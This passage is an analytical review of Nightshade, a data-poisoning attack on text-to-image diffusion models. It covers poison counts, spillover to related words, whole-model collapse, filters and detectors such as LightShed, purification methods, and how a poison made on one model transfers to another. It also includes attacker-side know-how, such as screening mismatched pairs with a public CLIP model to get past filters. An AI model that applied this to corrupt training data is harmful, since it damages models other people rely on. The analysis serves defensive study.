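With *c* at 0, a hundred examples push only ten times as hard as one. With *c* at 1, they push a hundred times as hard. Some invented values of *c* show what this does to the number of poisons:

| Examples | Average cosine similarity | Combined push, in units of one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 95 |
| 415 | 0.05 | 95 |
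| 900 | 0.01 | 95 |

A hundred well-matched poisons would have the same effect as 415 loosely matched ones, or 900 that barely agree. The tests found savings of about the same size, four and nine times. But the similarities in the table are made up, and Shan and colleagues did not publish measured ones, so the algebra shows only that the explanation could produce a saving of the right size.

One of their results fits the explanation less well. They trained a detector to look for unusual gradients in a dataset containing 1% poison, and it caught fewer than 32% of the poisons while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean data. Poisons with large gradients in a distinct direction ought to be easier to find. The detector may have missed a pattern that is visible only across the poisons as a group, or the gradients may be less extreme than intended. Published measurements of the gradients would settle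 the question.

### The Glaze test

A successful attack with Glaze, which also shifts an image's features, took 800 samples, about as many as with mismatched pairs. This is evidence that Nightshade's strength does not come from its altered pixels, the most elaborate part of the method.

So altering an image's features does not by itself make a strong poison, but the Glaze test is otherwise hard to interpret. Glaze alters little besides style, so the features of a dog may never move towards a cat. Shan and colleagues do not say which concepts they attacked with Glaze, whether they used focused captions, or what success rate they required. If they applied the 90% threshold they use elsewhere, needing 800 poisons is slightly better than the simple attack.

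### The missing control

The experiment that would explain the saving is to pair unaltered anchor cats with the focused dog captions and count how many such pairs it takes to corrupt "dog". The counts for the other combinations already exist:

| | Ordinary choice of pictures and captions | Generated anchors and focused captions |
|---|---|---|
| Picture plainly shows A, caption names C | 750–1,000 | Not tested |
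| Picture altered in feature space | About 800 (Glaze) | 100–200 (Nightshade) |

The earlier version of the paper, the final version, and the dissertation's account of the design and main results all say the altered photographs are supposed to avoid detection "while providing the same poison effect". Shan and colleagues give no measurement for that claim in any of the three, so the cell is empty.

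The training loss suggests that pairs with unaltered anchors should be at least as strong as Nightshade images, since an altered photograph probably keeps some of the dog's features. If so, 100 or fewer such pairs should be enough. The whole reduction in the number of poisons would then come from choosing pictures and captions well, and the 94 seconds of optimization would only hide the poison. A count well below 100 would mean that hiding the poison also weakens it. A count of several hundred would be surprising, because it would mean that the alteration adds something the loss argument leaves out.

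The test would take little compute by the study's standards, because it could update a pretrained model. Until someone runs it, the published counts compare a carefully made feature-space poison with a carelessly made mismatched one, so they are weak evidence about which kind is inherently stronger.

### More clean pictures, more poison

The number of poisons needed also depends on how many clean pictures counteract them. Shan and colleagues tested mismatched pairs on 15 objects of varying rarity and found that the attack worked better on the rarer ones. Its success correlated only weakly with how often the object's word appeared in captions, but strongly with how often that word or one close to it in meaning appeared. Pictures captioned "puppy", for example, evidently make "dog" harder to poison.

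For Nightshade they measured the relation directly. They trained LD-CC with extra clean pictures from LAION-5B and counted the poisons needed to reach a 90% success rate by CLIP. The count rose in a straight line, at about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept:

$$N_{\text{poison}} \approx 0.02 \times N_{\text{clean}}$$

Under the gradient explanation, the straight line means that the clean pictures' gradients share a direction. If they cancelled completely, their combined push would grow only with the square root of their number, and so would the number of poisons needed to match it. On this reading, the clean pictures interfere with one another only in part, and each poison has about the same effect as fifty clean pictures.

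For LD-CC's average of 2,260 related clean pictures per concept, the rule gives 45 poisons, which looks too low. Across the four models, 50 Nightshade samples gave success rates of 70% to 80%, not 90%. A likely reason is that 2,260 falls below the range of the chart in Shan's dissertation, whose horizontal axis is marked from 5,000 to 100,000 clean pictures, or 100 to 2,000 poisons. Perhaps the line flattens out at the low end because a model needs to see some minimum number of poisons, however rare the concept is.

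Mismatched pairs have no such line because Shan and colleagues did not repeat the measurement for them. The LD-CC results allow only a crude comparison. Poisoning succeeded 77% of the time with 500 mismatched pairs, equal to 22% of the 2,260 clean pictures, and 92% of the time when the share rose to 44%. The poisons therefore usually succeeded even though clean pictures outnumbered them. The 2,260 include pictures whose captions name only a neighbouring concept, so the number that directly trained the model on the word may be much smaller.

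For a model trained from scratch on the 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, the 2% rule gives much larger poison counts than the headline results. The next table gives these counts, calculated from the paper's figures for how often each word or a closely related word appears in captions. The computing time assumes one graphics card taking 94 seconds per image.

| Concept | Share of pairs | Related clean pairs | Poisons at 2% | Computing time |
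|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 | 1.6 days |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 | 6 days |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 | 14 days |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 428 days |

Only the estimate for "alien" falls within the range that Shan and colleagues tested. The others assume that the same trend continues outside it. The table is still a useful check on the idea that about 100 images can corrupt any word, because corrupting most words in a model of this size trained from scratch would probably take thousands. A community of artists could supply that many, but one person would find it hard.

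### Why pretrained models need so few

The three pretrained models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images. Under the 2% rule, corrupting a concept would take 19,720 poisons, about a hundred times as many as the 200 Nightshade samples that were enough.

This is because the update did not include the 986,000 pictures, which affect the model only through what its weights already encode. If concepts are as common in the update's 100,000 pairs as they were in the original 600 million, the average concept has about 164 related pictures in the update, fewer than the 200 poisons.

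If one applies the rule to the update alone, it instead predicts too few poisons, since 2% of the 164 fresh clean pictures is about three. The model's earlier training clearly does make it harder to poison. SD-XL still showed only weak effects after 500 mismatched pairs, about three times the number of fresh clean pictures, and obvious effects took 1,000. So the number of poisons needed for an update depends on how strongly the earlier training resists change, and on how long and how fast the trainer runs the update. Shan and colleagues did not vary any of these, and they varied the amount of clean data only for LD-CC.

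A company that updates its model with 10 million new pairs would include about 16,000 pictures related to an average concept, so 200 poisons would be a small minority. The published tests don't show whether that update would behave like the small updates tested or more like LD-CC.

Shan and colleagues tested whether later clean data repairs a poisoned model. They took an SD-V2 model poisoned with 500 samples and updated it with increasing numbers of random pictures from LAION-5B. After 200,000 pictures, the attack's success rate had fallen only to 84%. This was a mild test because, at the same rate of 0.164%, only about 330 of those pictures would relate to the poisoned concept, fewer than the 500 poisons. A trainer who knew which word was poisoned could add thousands of clean pictures of that concept, but Shan and colleagues do not report how well this would work.

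### Styles fall more easily than objects

Mismatched pairs corrupted art styles more easily than objects on all four models. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a style fills the whole picture, while an object occupies only part of it. For example, a cartoon captioned as cubism is wrong throughout the image, but in a photograph of a cat on grass captioned as a dog, only the cat is wrong.

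The explanation is plausible, but there are two others. First, some styles are rare, and the study found that rarer concepts need fewer poisons. "Anime" and its close relatives account for 0.036% of LAION-Aesthetic, against about 0.16% for the average concept in the study. Second, the test may be easier to fail for styles. CLIP had to choose among 30 of them, including Early, High and Northern Renaissance, as well as cubism, analytical cubism and synthetic cubism. A small change could move a picture from one of these to a similar one, and the test would count that as a successful attack. A picture of a dog has to change much more before it looks like a fire hydrant.

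Shan and colleagues write that they use the difference between styles and objects to build the stronger attack, Nightshade. However, their published procedure treats styles and objects the same except in the prompt for the anchor images. They do not report Nightshade's success rates separately for the two, so it is unclear whether the difference remains after the poisons are optimized.

### One batch of poison, several words

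A count of 100 samples per word understates the damage because the poison also affects words with similar meanings, an effect Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. They poisoned one concept at a time in SD-XL, then prompted the model for other concepts, grouped by their distance from the poisoned word in the text encoder's space.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of concepts | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
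|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A hundred poisons aimed at one word spoiled more than two thirds of the pictures for about 18 other words. The group of words farthest from the target is effectively unaffected, since even clean models fail up to 8% of the time. A trainer could not fix this by swapping "dog" for "puppy" in users' prompts.

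With 200 samples, widening the choice of captions to include ones that never mention the poisoned word raised the success rate from 79% to 90% for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6. The paper reports that the success rate on the target word itself fell by less than 1%, but its tables show a drop of two points, from 96% to 94%, with the same number of samples.

Poisoning a style also corrupts the pictures a model makes when prompted with the names of artists known for that style. The group poisoned 28 styles and asked for paintings by 195 associated artists without naming the style, as in "a painting by Picasso" after an attack on cubism. The attack succeeded on 77% to 81% of the pictures with 100 poisons, depending on the model, and on 91% to 96% with 200. Someone might therefore poison a style to protect a single artist, which would affect every other artist in it too. If the loss argument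 is right, the effect of mismatched pairs should spread in the same way, but the group tested only Nightshade samples.

### Enough poison to break the whole model

Attacking enough words leaves the model unable to draw anything. Shan and colleagues attacked randomly chosen nouns with 100 Nightshade samples each, then tested the model on 20,000 ordinary prompts. They measured how well the pictures match their prompts (higher is better) and FID, which is how far the pictures as a group differ from real ones (lower is better). Pure noise scores 0.20 on prompt matching and 49.4 on FID.

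| Model | Words poisoned | Total poisons | Poison in the training set | Prompt match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SD-XL | 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SD-XL | 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SD-XL | 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| LD-CC | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| LD-CC | 500 | 50,000 | 5% | 0.24 | 36.1 |

The abstract calls the number of attacks needed moderate, and 250 words is a small part of the vocabulary. But 250 attacks of 100 samples each put 25,000 poisons into an update of 100,000 clean pairs, so a fifth of the training data was poison, the same share as in the old estimate for classifiers. If the update had 50,000 clean pairs, the share was a third. The result for LD-CC is more striking, because poison made up only about 5% of its data when the damage reached a similar level. Shan and colleagues point out that LD-CC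 withstood twice as many poisoned words as SD-XL, but its run had ten times as many clean pairs.

They suspect that the poisons make it harder for the model to connect words with pictures in general, and they leave the cause for later work. They did not run the same test with mismatched pairs. The careful optimization may matter little at these quantities, and any 25,000 wrongly captioned pictures might do similar harm in such a small update.

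## What filters, detectors and people can see

A mismatched-caption poison might be an unaltered picture of a cat captioned "a dog on the grass". Checks that compare captions with pictures should catch it more easily than a Nightshade picture of a dog, which has altered pixels but a fitting caption. Checks that look for tampering can only catch the Nightshade picture. Other checks use the encoder's output, which is what the model receives, and there the two poisons should look much the same.

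### Does the caption fit the picture?

Many trainers already run an alignment filter that discards every image-caption pair scoring below a chosen cut-off. A higher cut-off catches more poisons but also discards more clean data.

Shan and colleagues set the filter's cut-off to discard 10% of clean LAION pairs, and it caught 89% of mismatched pairs and 47% of Nightshade images. Their defence tests used 300 poisons per concept, so an average of 159 Nightshade images got through, and filtering lowered that attack's success rate by less than 4%. Only 33 of 300 mismatched pairs would get through, and the mismatched-pair attack needs hundreds.

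Nightshade images pass because the alteration has little effect on the filter's alignment model. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the different tasks the networks learned. An alignment model learns to match pictures with text, so it responds mostly to high-level content, such as whether there is a dog. A diffusion model's image encoder learns to reconstruct pictures, so it also responds to fine detail, where the attacker hides the change. The alignment model therefore still scores an altered picture of a dog as a good match for the caption "dog".

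The explanation accounts for only part of the result. The filter discarded Nightshade images almost five times as often as clean ones, so some of the shift towards the cat evidently reaches the alignment model's features. If the alteration had no effect on that model, the filter would discard them about as often as clean images, or less often, because the attacker picks captions that centre on the dog. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer might customize an alignment model to respond more strongly to these alterations, but leave that for later work.

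A simpler change that might also help is for the trainer to encode and decode each picture with the autoencoder and run the alignment filter on the output. A strong poison should decode to a picture of a cat, which no longer fits its dog caption. A poison that still looks like a dog after decoding is probably weak.

### How many poisons must an attacker plant?

The filter widens the gap between the two kinds of poison. The next table uses the catch rates above to calculate how many samples of each kind are needed before filtering, which is the number that has to reach the training set divided by the share that passes. The first two rows use counts that gave success rates of roughly 70% to 80% on LD-CC, and the last two use counts that gave more than 90% on SD-XL.

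| Poisons that must reach training | Share that passes the filter | Poisons to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mismatched pairs | 11% | 4,546 |
| 50 Nightshade images | 53% | 95 |
| 1,000 mismatched pairs | 11% | 9,091 |
| 200 Nightshade images | 53% | 378 |

In the first comparison, the simple attack needs ten times as many samples as Nightshade without a filter and 48 times as many with one. In the second, the filter raises the ratio from five to 24.

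This assumes that the poisons that pass the filter are as strong as the ones that don't, which is doubtful for mismatched pairs. A cat picture that scores well with a dog caption may show an ambiguous animal, or its caption may mention the dog only in passing, and either kind of pair would teach the model less. But the attacker can download a public CLIP model, score her own pairs, and post only the ones that pass. She would need to score about 4,546 candidates to find 500, but would only have to plant those 500. Stock photographs of cats are free, so the filter would cost her very little.

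An attacker who swaps the picture behind a link may avoid the filter, because LAION's compilers scored each pair when they built the list, and an image that changes afterwards stays on it. Whoever downloads the images has to run the filter again to notice. Carlini and colleagues, who demonstrated the swap, propose publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image with the list, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. This takes less computation than filtering again and would stop swaps, but it would not affect poisons already in place when the compilers made the list.

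### The reported precision does not apply to a real dataset

Shan and colleagues also give the filter's precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are poison. They report 91% for mismatched pairs and 63% for Nightshade images, which makes the filter sound much better than it would be in use. Precision depends on how much poison there is to find:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,P}{r\,P+f\,N}$$

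Here *P* is the number of poisons, *N* the number of clean pairs, *r* the share of poisons the filter catches and *f* the share of clean pairs it flags by mistake. With 300 poisons in an update of 100,000 clean pairs, as in the tests on pretrained models, a filter with an *f* of 10% would flag 10,000 clean pairs.

| Poison | Caught, out of 300 | Clean pairs flagged | Precision by this arithmetic | Precision reported |
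|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs | 267 | 10,000 | 2.6% | 91% |
| Nightshade | 141 | 10,000 | 1.4% | 63% |

At these rates, the trainer discards about 37 clean pairs for every mismatched pair caught and 71 for every Nightshade image caught. With a million clean pairs, as in LD-CC, the trainer discards roughly ten times as many clean pairs per poison caught.

The reported figures must come from test sets with a much higher share of poison. Solving the formula for *N* gives about 264 clean pairs per 300 poisons for the 91% figure and about 830 for the 63% figure, so poison would have made up about half of one set and a quarter of the other. Shan and colleagues don't state the proportions. They may have pooled 300 poisons for each of the study's 121 concepts, 36,300 in all, with 100,000 clean pairs, which would give a precision of 63%. But the same pool would give 76% for mismatched pairs,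 not the reported 91%, so the match may be a coincidence.

The catch rate and the false-positive rate are the figures to rely on because they don't depend on the mix of poisoned and clean data. The effect of losing 10% of the clean data depends on which 10% is lost. An alignment filter mostly removes badly captioned pictures, which a trainer may not want anyway.

### Checks on the data as the model receives it

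If the loss argument is right, a check that looks only at the latent and the caption should treat both poisons alike.

One check runs every image-caption pair through a clean, already trained model and discards those with the highest training loss. The loss should be high when, for example, a dog caption is paired with the latent of a cat. Shan and colleagues found that this check caught 47% of Nightshade images while flagging 10% of clean data, and that removing everything flagged lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5%. They attribute the poor result to the variety and noise in web images and captions, which give many ordinary pairs a high loss too. They add that unusual clean images help a model generate unusual things, so discarding them could do more harm than discarding badly captioned ones.

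The reported precision for this test is 73%. The catch rate and false-positive rate are the same as for the alignment filter on Nightshade images, so the formula should give the same precision for both if the test sets were alike. The difference between 73% and 63% means that either the test sets differed or one of the figures is wrong.

If a trainer used both filters and their mistakes were independent, 28% of Nightshade images, or 84 out of 300, would pass both, and the trainer would lose 19% of the clean data. If the filters mostly catch the same images, the second adds almost nothing. Eighty-four images is still more than the 50 that gave success rates of 70% to 80%, and an attacker could compensate for the filtering by planting a few hundred more.

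Mismatched pairs should evade the loss filter no better than Nightshade images, and perhaps less well, because a real cat image has exactly a cat's features, while an altered dog image may keep some of a dog's. Comparing the two kinds of poison on this filter would be an easy way to find out how closely the altered images match their target's features.

The gradient detector caught fewer than 32% of poisons at the same false-positive rate, so it would leave at least 204 of 300 in place. About that many poisons corrupted all four models in the main tests.

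Both poisons also need captions that name the target concept, which makes that word more common in the training data. A trainer could count how often each concept appears and look for sudden rises. Shan and colleagues object that this works only if the mix of concepts stays fixed, and that in real web data it shifts with the news, fashions and the country the pages come from.

The objection is weaker for small updates. About 100 captions in an update of 100,000 would mention a dog, at the rate in LAION-Aesthetic. Adding 200 Nightshade images would triple that number, and adding 1,000 mismatched pairs would multiply it by eleven. A change in fashion rarely increases the use of an everyday word that much. The objection is strong for large datasets. The poisons needed for LD-CC were about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept, so the count for "dog" would rise by only about 2%, however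 large the collection. Mismatched pairs are easier to spot this way, since 500 of them would raise the count on LD-CC by about 22%.

A trainer can only learn from caption counts which word may be targeted. If the word is "dog", she must then drop every new image captioned "dog" or look through them. Looking works much better against mismatched-caption poisons, whose images visibly differ from their captions, than against feature-space poisons, whose images still look like dogs.

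### A detector trained on the alteration

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) looks directly for the altered pixels, whereas the checks so far were designed for other purposes or look for side effects. In testing, it correctly identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

The detector relies on Nightshade and Glaze being publicly available. Together they have had about 8.8 million downloads, according to the LightShed project page. A trainer can run her own pictures through them to make as many examples as she likes, then subtract each original from its protected copy to get the exact alteration. Foerster and colleagues used such examples to teach a network what the alterations look like.

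Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the design in more detail. LightShed is an autoencoder, like the network that compresses pictures for Stable Diffusion, but with a different job. Its encoder suppresses what the picture shows, and its decoder outputs an estimate of the alteration alone. For a clean picture, the ideal output is blank. The program then measures the Shannon entropy of this output, which is a measure of how varied its values are:

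$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output that has the value *i*. A blank output has only one value and an entropy of zero. An output with four equally common values has an entropy of 2. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected, and subtracts the estimated alteration to produce a cleaned copy.

The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a PhD student, called the 99.98% "accuracy" in its June 2025 announcement, but it is the share of poisoned images that LightShed caught. The result for clean images is a separate figure, and the difference matters because nearly all the pictures in a real dataset are clean. Even if LightShed flagged none of 1,000 clean test images, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule. In an update of 100,000 pairs, that would mean about 300 false alarms,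 as many as the poisons in the tests described above. Still, losing 0.3% of the clean data is far better than losing 10%, as the other filters did.

If one Nightshade image in 5,000 gets past the detector, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 to get 50 into the training set, compared with 95 to get the same number past the alignment filter. Making the 250,000 images at 94 seconds each would take one graphics card about nine months. Mismatched pairs would pass the detector because their pixels are unaltered.

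LightShed's main limitation is that it needs examples to train on. Foerster and colleagues report that it generalizes across protection tools, so a single trained model can recognize several of them. This is good evidence that the tools have something in common, but weaker evidence that LightShed would detect an attacker's private version of Nightshade that uses a different encoder, since the trainer would have no samples of it. An artist who relies on a public app can't keep her tool secret. She also can't update pictures that scrapers have already copied, so any protection has to hold up against detectors built years later.

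The researchers describe their work as a warning to artists and, according to the LightShed page, give the code only to people who request it for research. A company with a large machine-learning staff could probably build its own version from the published design.

### What gives the alteration away

Martin and colleagues tried to find out why LightShed works. They took nine pictures in different artistic styles and made four versions of each: the original, one protected with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze, all at the tools' default settings. They then ran all 36 pictures through LightShed without retraining it.

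Inside LightShed, the pictures grouped mainly by subject. The four versions of each artwork stayed together, with the Nightshade version slightly apart from the original. The encoder's middle layers, especially the third, responded most strongly to the alterations, while the deeper layers hardly responded. A network that responds at this level is detecting texture more than subject, which fits Shan and colleagues' explanation of why alignment filters are weak.

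Martin and colleagues conclude that the tools deform features in a structured way without shifting the picture's meaning. That holds for LightShed's features, but Nightshade targets an image generator's encoder, and LightShed learned to ignore what a picture shows. Its features would stay grouped by subject whether or not the dog image had acquired a cat's latent, so the experiment can't show whether the poison works.

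When the researchers applied Glaze on top of Nightshade, the combination was more detectable, and LightShed responded to it much as it did to Glaze alone. An artist who used both tools would therefore not succeed in hiding one behind the other.

The researchers also report that the alterations follow the outlines and textures of the picture instead of spreading like random noise. They base this partly on an analysis of spatial frequencies, meaning how much of a picture consists of fine detail and how much of broad shapes. Both tools added or removed energy along directions already prominent in the picture. The researchers also blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measured how much the result differed from the protected version. This evidence is weaker, because blacking out a bright patch makes a big difference whatever the alteration looks like. The test therefore mostly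 measures how bright each part of the picture is.

The study used only nine artworks, and its account of the middle layers is inconsistent. According to the text, Nightshade images caused the strongest reactions, but according to the caption of an example, Glaze and the combined protection did. The broad finding that the alterations have a regular structure a network can learn is better supported, because LightShed could not work otherwise.

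An attacker trying to escape a detector of this kind would want alterations that look more random. Martin and colleagues tested artificial noise of varying strength and coverage, and found that its randomness, placement and spatial frequency all affect how easily LightShed detects it. Nightshade's alterations are more constrained than this noise because they have to push the encoder's output towards that of a particular cat image. How random they can become while still doing this is an open question.

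### Washing the alteration out

A trainer who can clean every picture may not need to know which ones are poisoned. Martin and colleagues describe an older cleaning method called noisy upscaling. The trainer adds random noise to a picture and runs it through a model that sharpens noisy images, which replaces the fine detail along with much of the alteration. Rough or heavily textured pictures hide the alteration better, and flat-coloured ones are easier to clean. In some tests, people could not reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the originals.

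A second method, IMPRESS, searches for a picture that is close to the protected one and changes little when passed through the autoencoder. It exploits the same weakness that the decoding check above would. IMPRESS partly removed Glaze's protection, but later work disputes how well it performs under realistic conditions.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that removing protective alterations no longer requires a special program, because ordinary image-to-image models, which take a picture and return a modified version, can do it. In a user study on pictures protected with Mist, a tool that disrupts the denoising process, this approach did better than LightShed. The researchers informed the makers of the affected tools and expect the threat to grow as the models improve.

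This is strong evidence that a fixed alteration is fragile protection. The evidence is indirect for Nightshade, because the user study concerned Mist and a picture can look clean to people and still affect an encoder. The decisive test for Nightshade would be to train a generator on the cleaned pictures and prompt it for a dog. There is good reason to expect it to produce one, because the attacker needs 500 careful optimization steps to move the features, and a model that redraws the fine detail is unlikely to preserve the result.

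Cleaning every picture also takes a lot of computing time. If one pass takes five seconds on a graphics card, which is an assumed figure, an update of 100,000 pictures would take a manageable 139 hours. The 600 million pictures of LAION-Aesthetic would take more than 800,000 hours, over five times as long as training the first Stable Diffusion. A trainer at that scale would do better to run a fast detector first, then clean or delete only the pictures it flags.

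None of these methods affects a mismatched pair, because a cleaned picture of a cat still shows a cat and still has the caption "dog".

### Detection as a form of success

Many artists are happy for trainers to delete the flagged pictures. Shan and colleagues argue that if a trainer detects Nightshade images and leaves them out of the training set, the alteration has worked as a "do-not-train" mark, which is what the artist wanted. They present Nightshade as a last defence against scrapers that ignore opt-out lists and similar requests. On this view, the tool is meant to deter unlicensed use by making it riskier or more expensive, and it is already doing so when a company pays for a detector or avoids protected art.

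A 99.98% detection rate need not worry an illustrator who only wants to stay out of the data, since a trainer that discards the detected images leaves the artwork out. Removing the poison is a greater threat. LightShed produces a cleaned copy that a trainer can use, and the University of Cambridge quotes Foerster as saying that artists who use Nightshade "are still at risk" of having their work used for training. If cleaning is cheap, the trainer gets the artwork after all, and the only deterrent left is the cost of running the program. The strength of that deterrent may depend on the trainer. A firm that wants a few thousand works by a particular illustrator can afford to clean them, while one that collects hundreds of millions of pictures has little reason to clean any single one.

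The reply also applies only to people protecting their own pictures. An attacker who wants a rival's model to draw cats for "dog" gains nothing when the rival deletes the poison. LightShed is a serious obstacle for her, and she may do better with mismatched pairs that she has screened with CLIP.

### Do people notice?

The main studies of Nightshade do not establish whether people can see the poison. Raters in the study by Shan and colleagues saw only generated pictures, not the altered photographs, so their ratings do not measure whether the poison is visible. Martin and colleagues assume that the tools' changes are invisible and say they did not recheck this. The LightShed researchers and their university also call the distortions invisible, but they tested only whether a program could find them.

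The perturbation budget is 0.07 on the LPIPS scale, which averages over the whole picture, so a change can stay within the budget and still be obvious. In a hypothetical drawing where an alteration scored 0 on 95% of the area and 1 on the other 5%, the average would be 0.05, but anyone could see the damage. The risk is real for art with flat colours or empty backgrounds, which have no texture to hide a change. The budget is also a soft limit, so some images may exceed it.

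The right test of whether people notice an alteration depends on who is looking. An artist compares the protected picture with her original and wants to know whether it still looks like her work. Someone checking a dataset has no original, and sees the altered picture among thousands of others with compression marks, watermarks and poor lighting. The checker could easily miss an alteration that annoys the artist. Researchers could test what a checker would notice by mixing altered and unaltered pictures and asking people whether each one was altered. Random guessing would get about half right.

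People will see only a small part of the data. At two seconds a picture, one person would need 56 hours to look through an update of 100,000 pictures, and 38 years without a break to look through 600 million. More likely, a filter will flag suspicious pairs and a person will review them. With 300 poisons in the update, the alignment filter would flag about 10,000 pairs, which a reviewer could look through in less than six hours. The reviewer would quickly pick out the 267 flagged poisons if they were cat pictures with dog captions. If the poisons were Nightshade images, the reviewer would see 141 correctly captioned pictures of dogs and would probably put them back.

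## Whether a poison made on one model works on another

A mismatched-caption poison is wrong for any model that trains on it, but a feature-space poison depends on the model's image encoder. The pixel changes that get it past a reviewer work only on models whose encoders respond to them much as the attacker's surrogate did. For any other model, the poison is a slightly noisy photograph of a dog with an accurate caption, and training on it would strengthen the correct meaning of "dog".

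The effect on a new model should depend on how far the alteration moves the dog towards the cat in the trainer's encoder, F′. A simple measure is the share of the distance it covers:

$$\tau = 1-\frac{\lVert F'(x+\delta)-F'(x^a)\rVert_2}{\lVert F'(x)-F'(x^a)\rVert_2}$$

As before, *x* is the dog photograph, δ the alteration and *xᵃ* the anchor cat. τ is 0 if the alteration brings the dog no closer to the cat, and 1 if the altered dog's features match the cat's exactly. A mismatched pair scores 1 on every encoder because its picture is the cat. In the earlier invented example, the dog's latent was (2, 0, 1), the cat's (0, 2, 1) and the slightly altered dog's (0.5, 1.5, 1), so τ is 0.75 on the attacker's own encoder. A second encoder might place the dog at (1, 3, 0), the cat at (3, 1, 0) and the altered dog at (1.2, 2.8, 0), so τ is 0.1 and the picture is still essentially a dog to that encoder.

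Anyone with two open encoders could calculate τ in minutes. Shan and colleagues instead trained poisoned models and counted the failures. This tests the threat more directly but makes it harder to tell why a poison did or didn't transfer.

### Sixteen pairings of attacker and trainer

The attacker built Nightshade poisons with a clean copy of one of the study's four models, and the trainer used the same model or one of the others. Each run contained 200 poison samples, and the CLIP classifier classified the results. The averages in the last row and column are calculated from the published figures and exclude same-model pairings.

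| Attacker's model | Trainer uses LD-CC | SD-V2 | SD-XL | DeepFloyd | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| SD-V2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| SD-XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| Average from the other three | 88% | 81% | 77% | 85% | 83% |

The poison carried over between the four models. The attack succeeded 91% of the time on average when attacker and trainer used the same model and 83% when they used different ones, with a low of 72% for the worst pairing. If the alterations had no effect on a new model, the poisons would be 200 accurately captioned photographs, and the model should fail about as often as a clean one, which is 8% of the time or less.

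An eight-point drop can be equivalent to losing many samples, because success rates flatten out as they approach 100%. On SD-XL, 200 poisons made with other models succeeded 72% to 80% of the time, about the same as 50 poisons made with a copy of the trainer's model. Using the wrong surrogate may therefore reduce the samples' strength by three quarters. Mismatched pairs had only weak effects on SD-XL at 500 samples and reached 85% on the pretrained models at 750, so 200 transferred Nightshade images are probably still more effective than 500 mismatched pairs, though the reduction in samples needed shrinks to about threefold.

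This comparison is rough because the study has no row for mismatched pairs and tested transfer at only one sample count. Mismatched pairs are made without a surrogate, so that row would need only one figure for each trainer's model. The closest published figures are for 1,000 pairs, which succeeded over 90% of the time on all four models. The rates were nearly the same despite the models' very different designs, as one would expect when the picture simply doesn't match its caption. A transfer test with 50 Nightshade samples would be more informative than one with 200, because success rates would be further from 100% and differences between models would be easier to see.

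Picture size is another gap, because Stable Diffusion XL normally works at 1,024 pixels, not 512. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), a study of protecting pictures from imitation, uses a more realistic set-up, in which the trainer's program enlarges the altered pictures from 512 to 1,024 pixels before training SDXL on them.

### Why SD-XL makes the best surrogate

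Poisons made with SD-XL lost the least effectiveness on other models, and poisons made with LD-CC lost the most. Shan and colleagues suggest that SD-XL is the better model, so the image features it extracts generalize more widely. Earlier work on fooling classifiers had found the same pattern.

The explanation is reasonable, but in Nightshade's procedure the surrogate generates the anchor images and ranks the captions as well as supplying the encoder. LD-CC was trained on a million pairs and SD-XL on more than 600 million, so LD-CC's pictures of a fire hydrant or a giraffe are probably much worse. A poor anchor gives the altered photograph a poor target on every model, even one with the same encoder. The group could have separated the two causes by using the same anchors and captions throughout and changing only the encoder.

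SD-XL is also the hardest model to attack with poisons made on another model. Poisons made on SD-XL did almost as well on SD-V2 as those made on SD-V2 itself (85% against 87%), but poisons made on SD-V2 fell 13 points short of SD-XL's own when used on SD-XL. This may be because a more accurate encoder's output is harder to change. An alteration strong enough to change it would also work on a weaker encoder, while one that exploits a weaker encoder's quirks might have little effect on a better one. Measuring τ in both directions would test this.

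### What the models have in common

Shan and colleagues do not say which of the four models share an image encoder. The three latent models are related. LD-CC follows Rombach and colleagues' method, and Stable Diffusion 2 is based on the same work and appears to have kept the encoder from earlier Stable Diffusion versions. SDXL uses a newly trained autoencoder of the same design. DeepFloyd has no encoder of this kind.

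LD-CC and SD-V2 may therefore have the same encoder. If so, an altered photograph has the same latent in both, and a poison moved from one to the other isn't weakened by a change of encoder. Yet LD-CC's poisons did 11 points worse on SD-V2 than SD-V2's own, and SD-V2's did 9 points worse on LD-CC than LD-CC's own. Poisons made with SD-XL, which has a different encoder, matched or beat these results on both models. Much of the drop in the table may therefore come from the anchors and captions. If it does, poisons transfer between related encoders better than the averages suggest.

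Other work confirms that these attacks work mainly through the encoder. *CAT* (2025) compared nine methods of altering pictures to protect them from latent diffusion models, and all nine shifted the latents further than random noise of the same size. In a small experiment, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) left out the encoder and computed an attack directly on the latents. This attack could exploit only the noise predictor and was much weaker.

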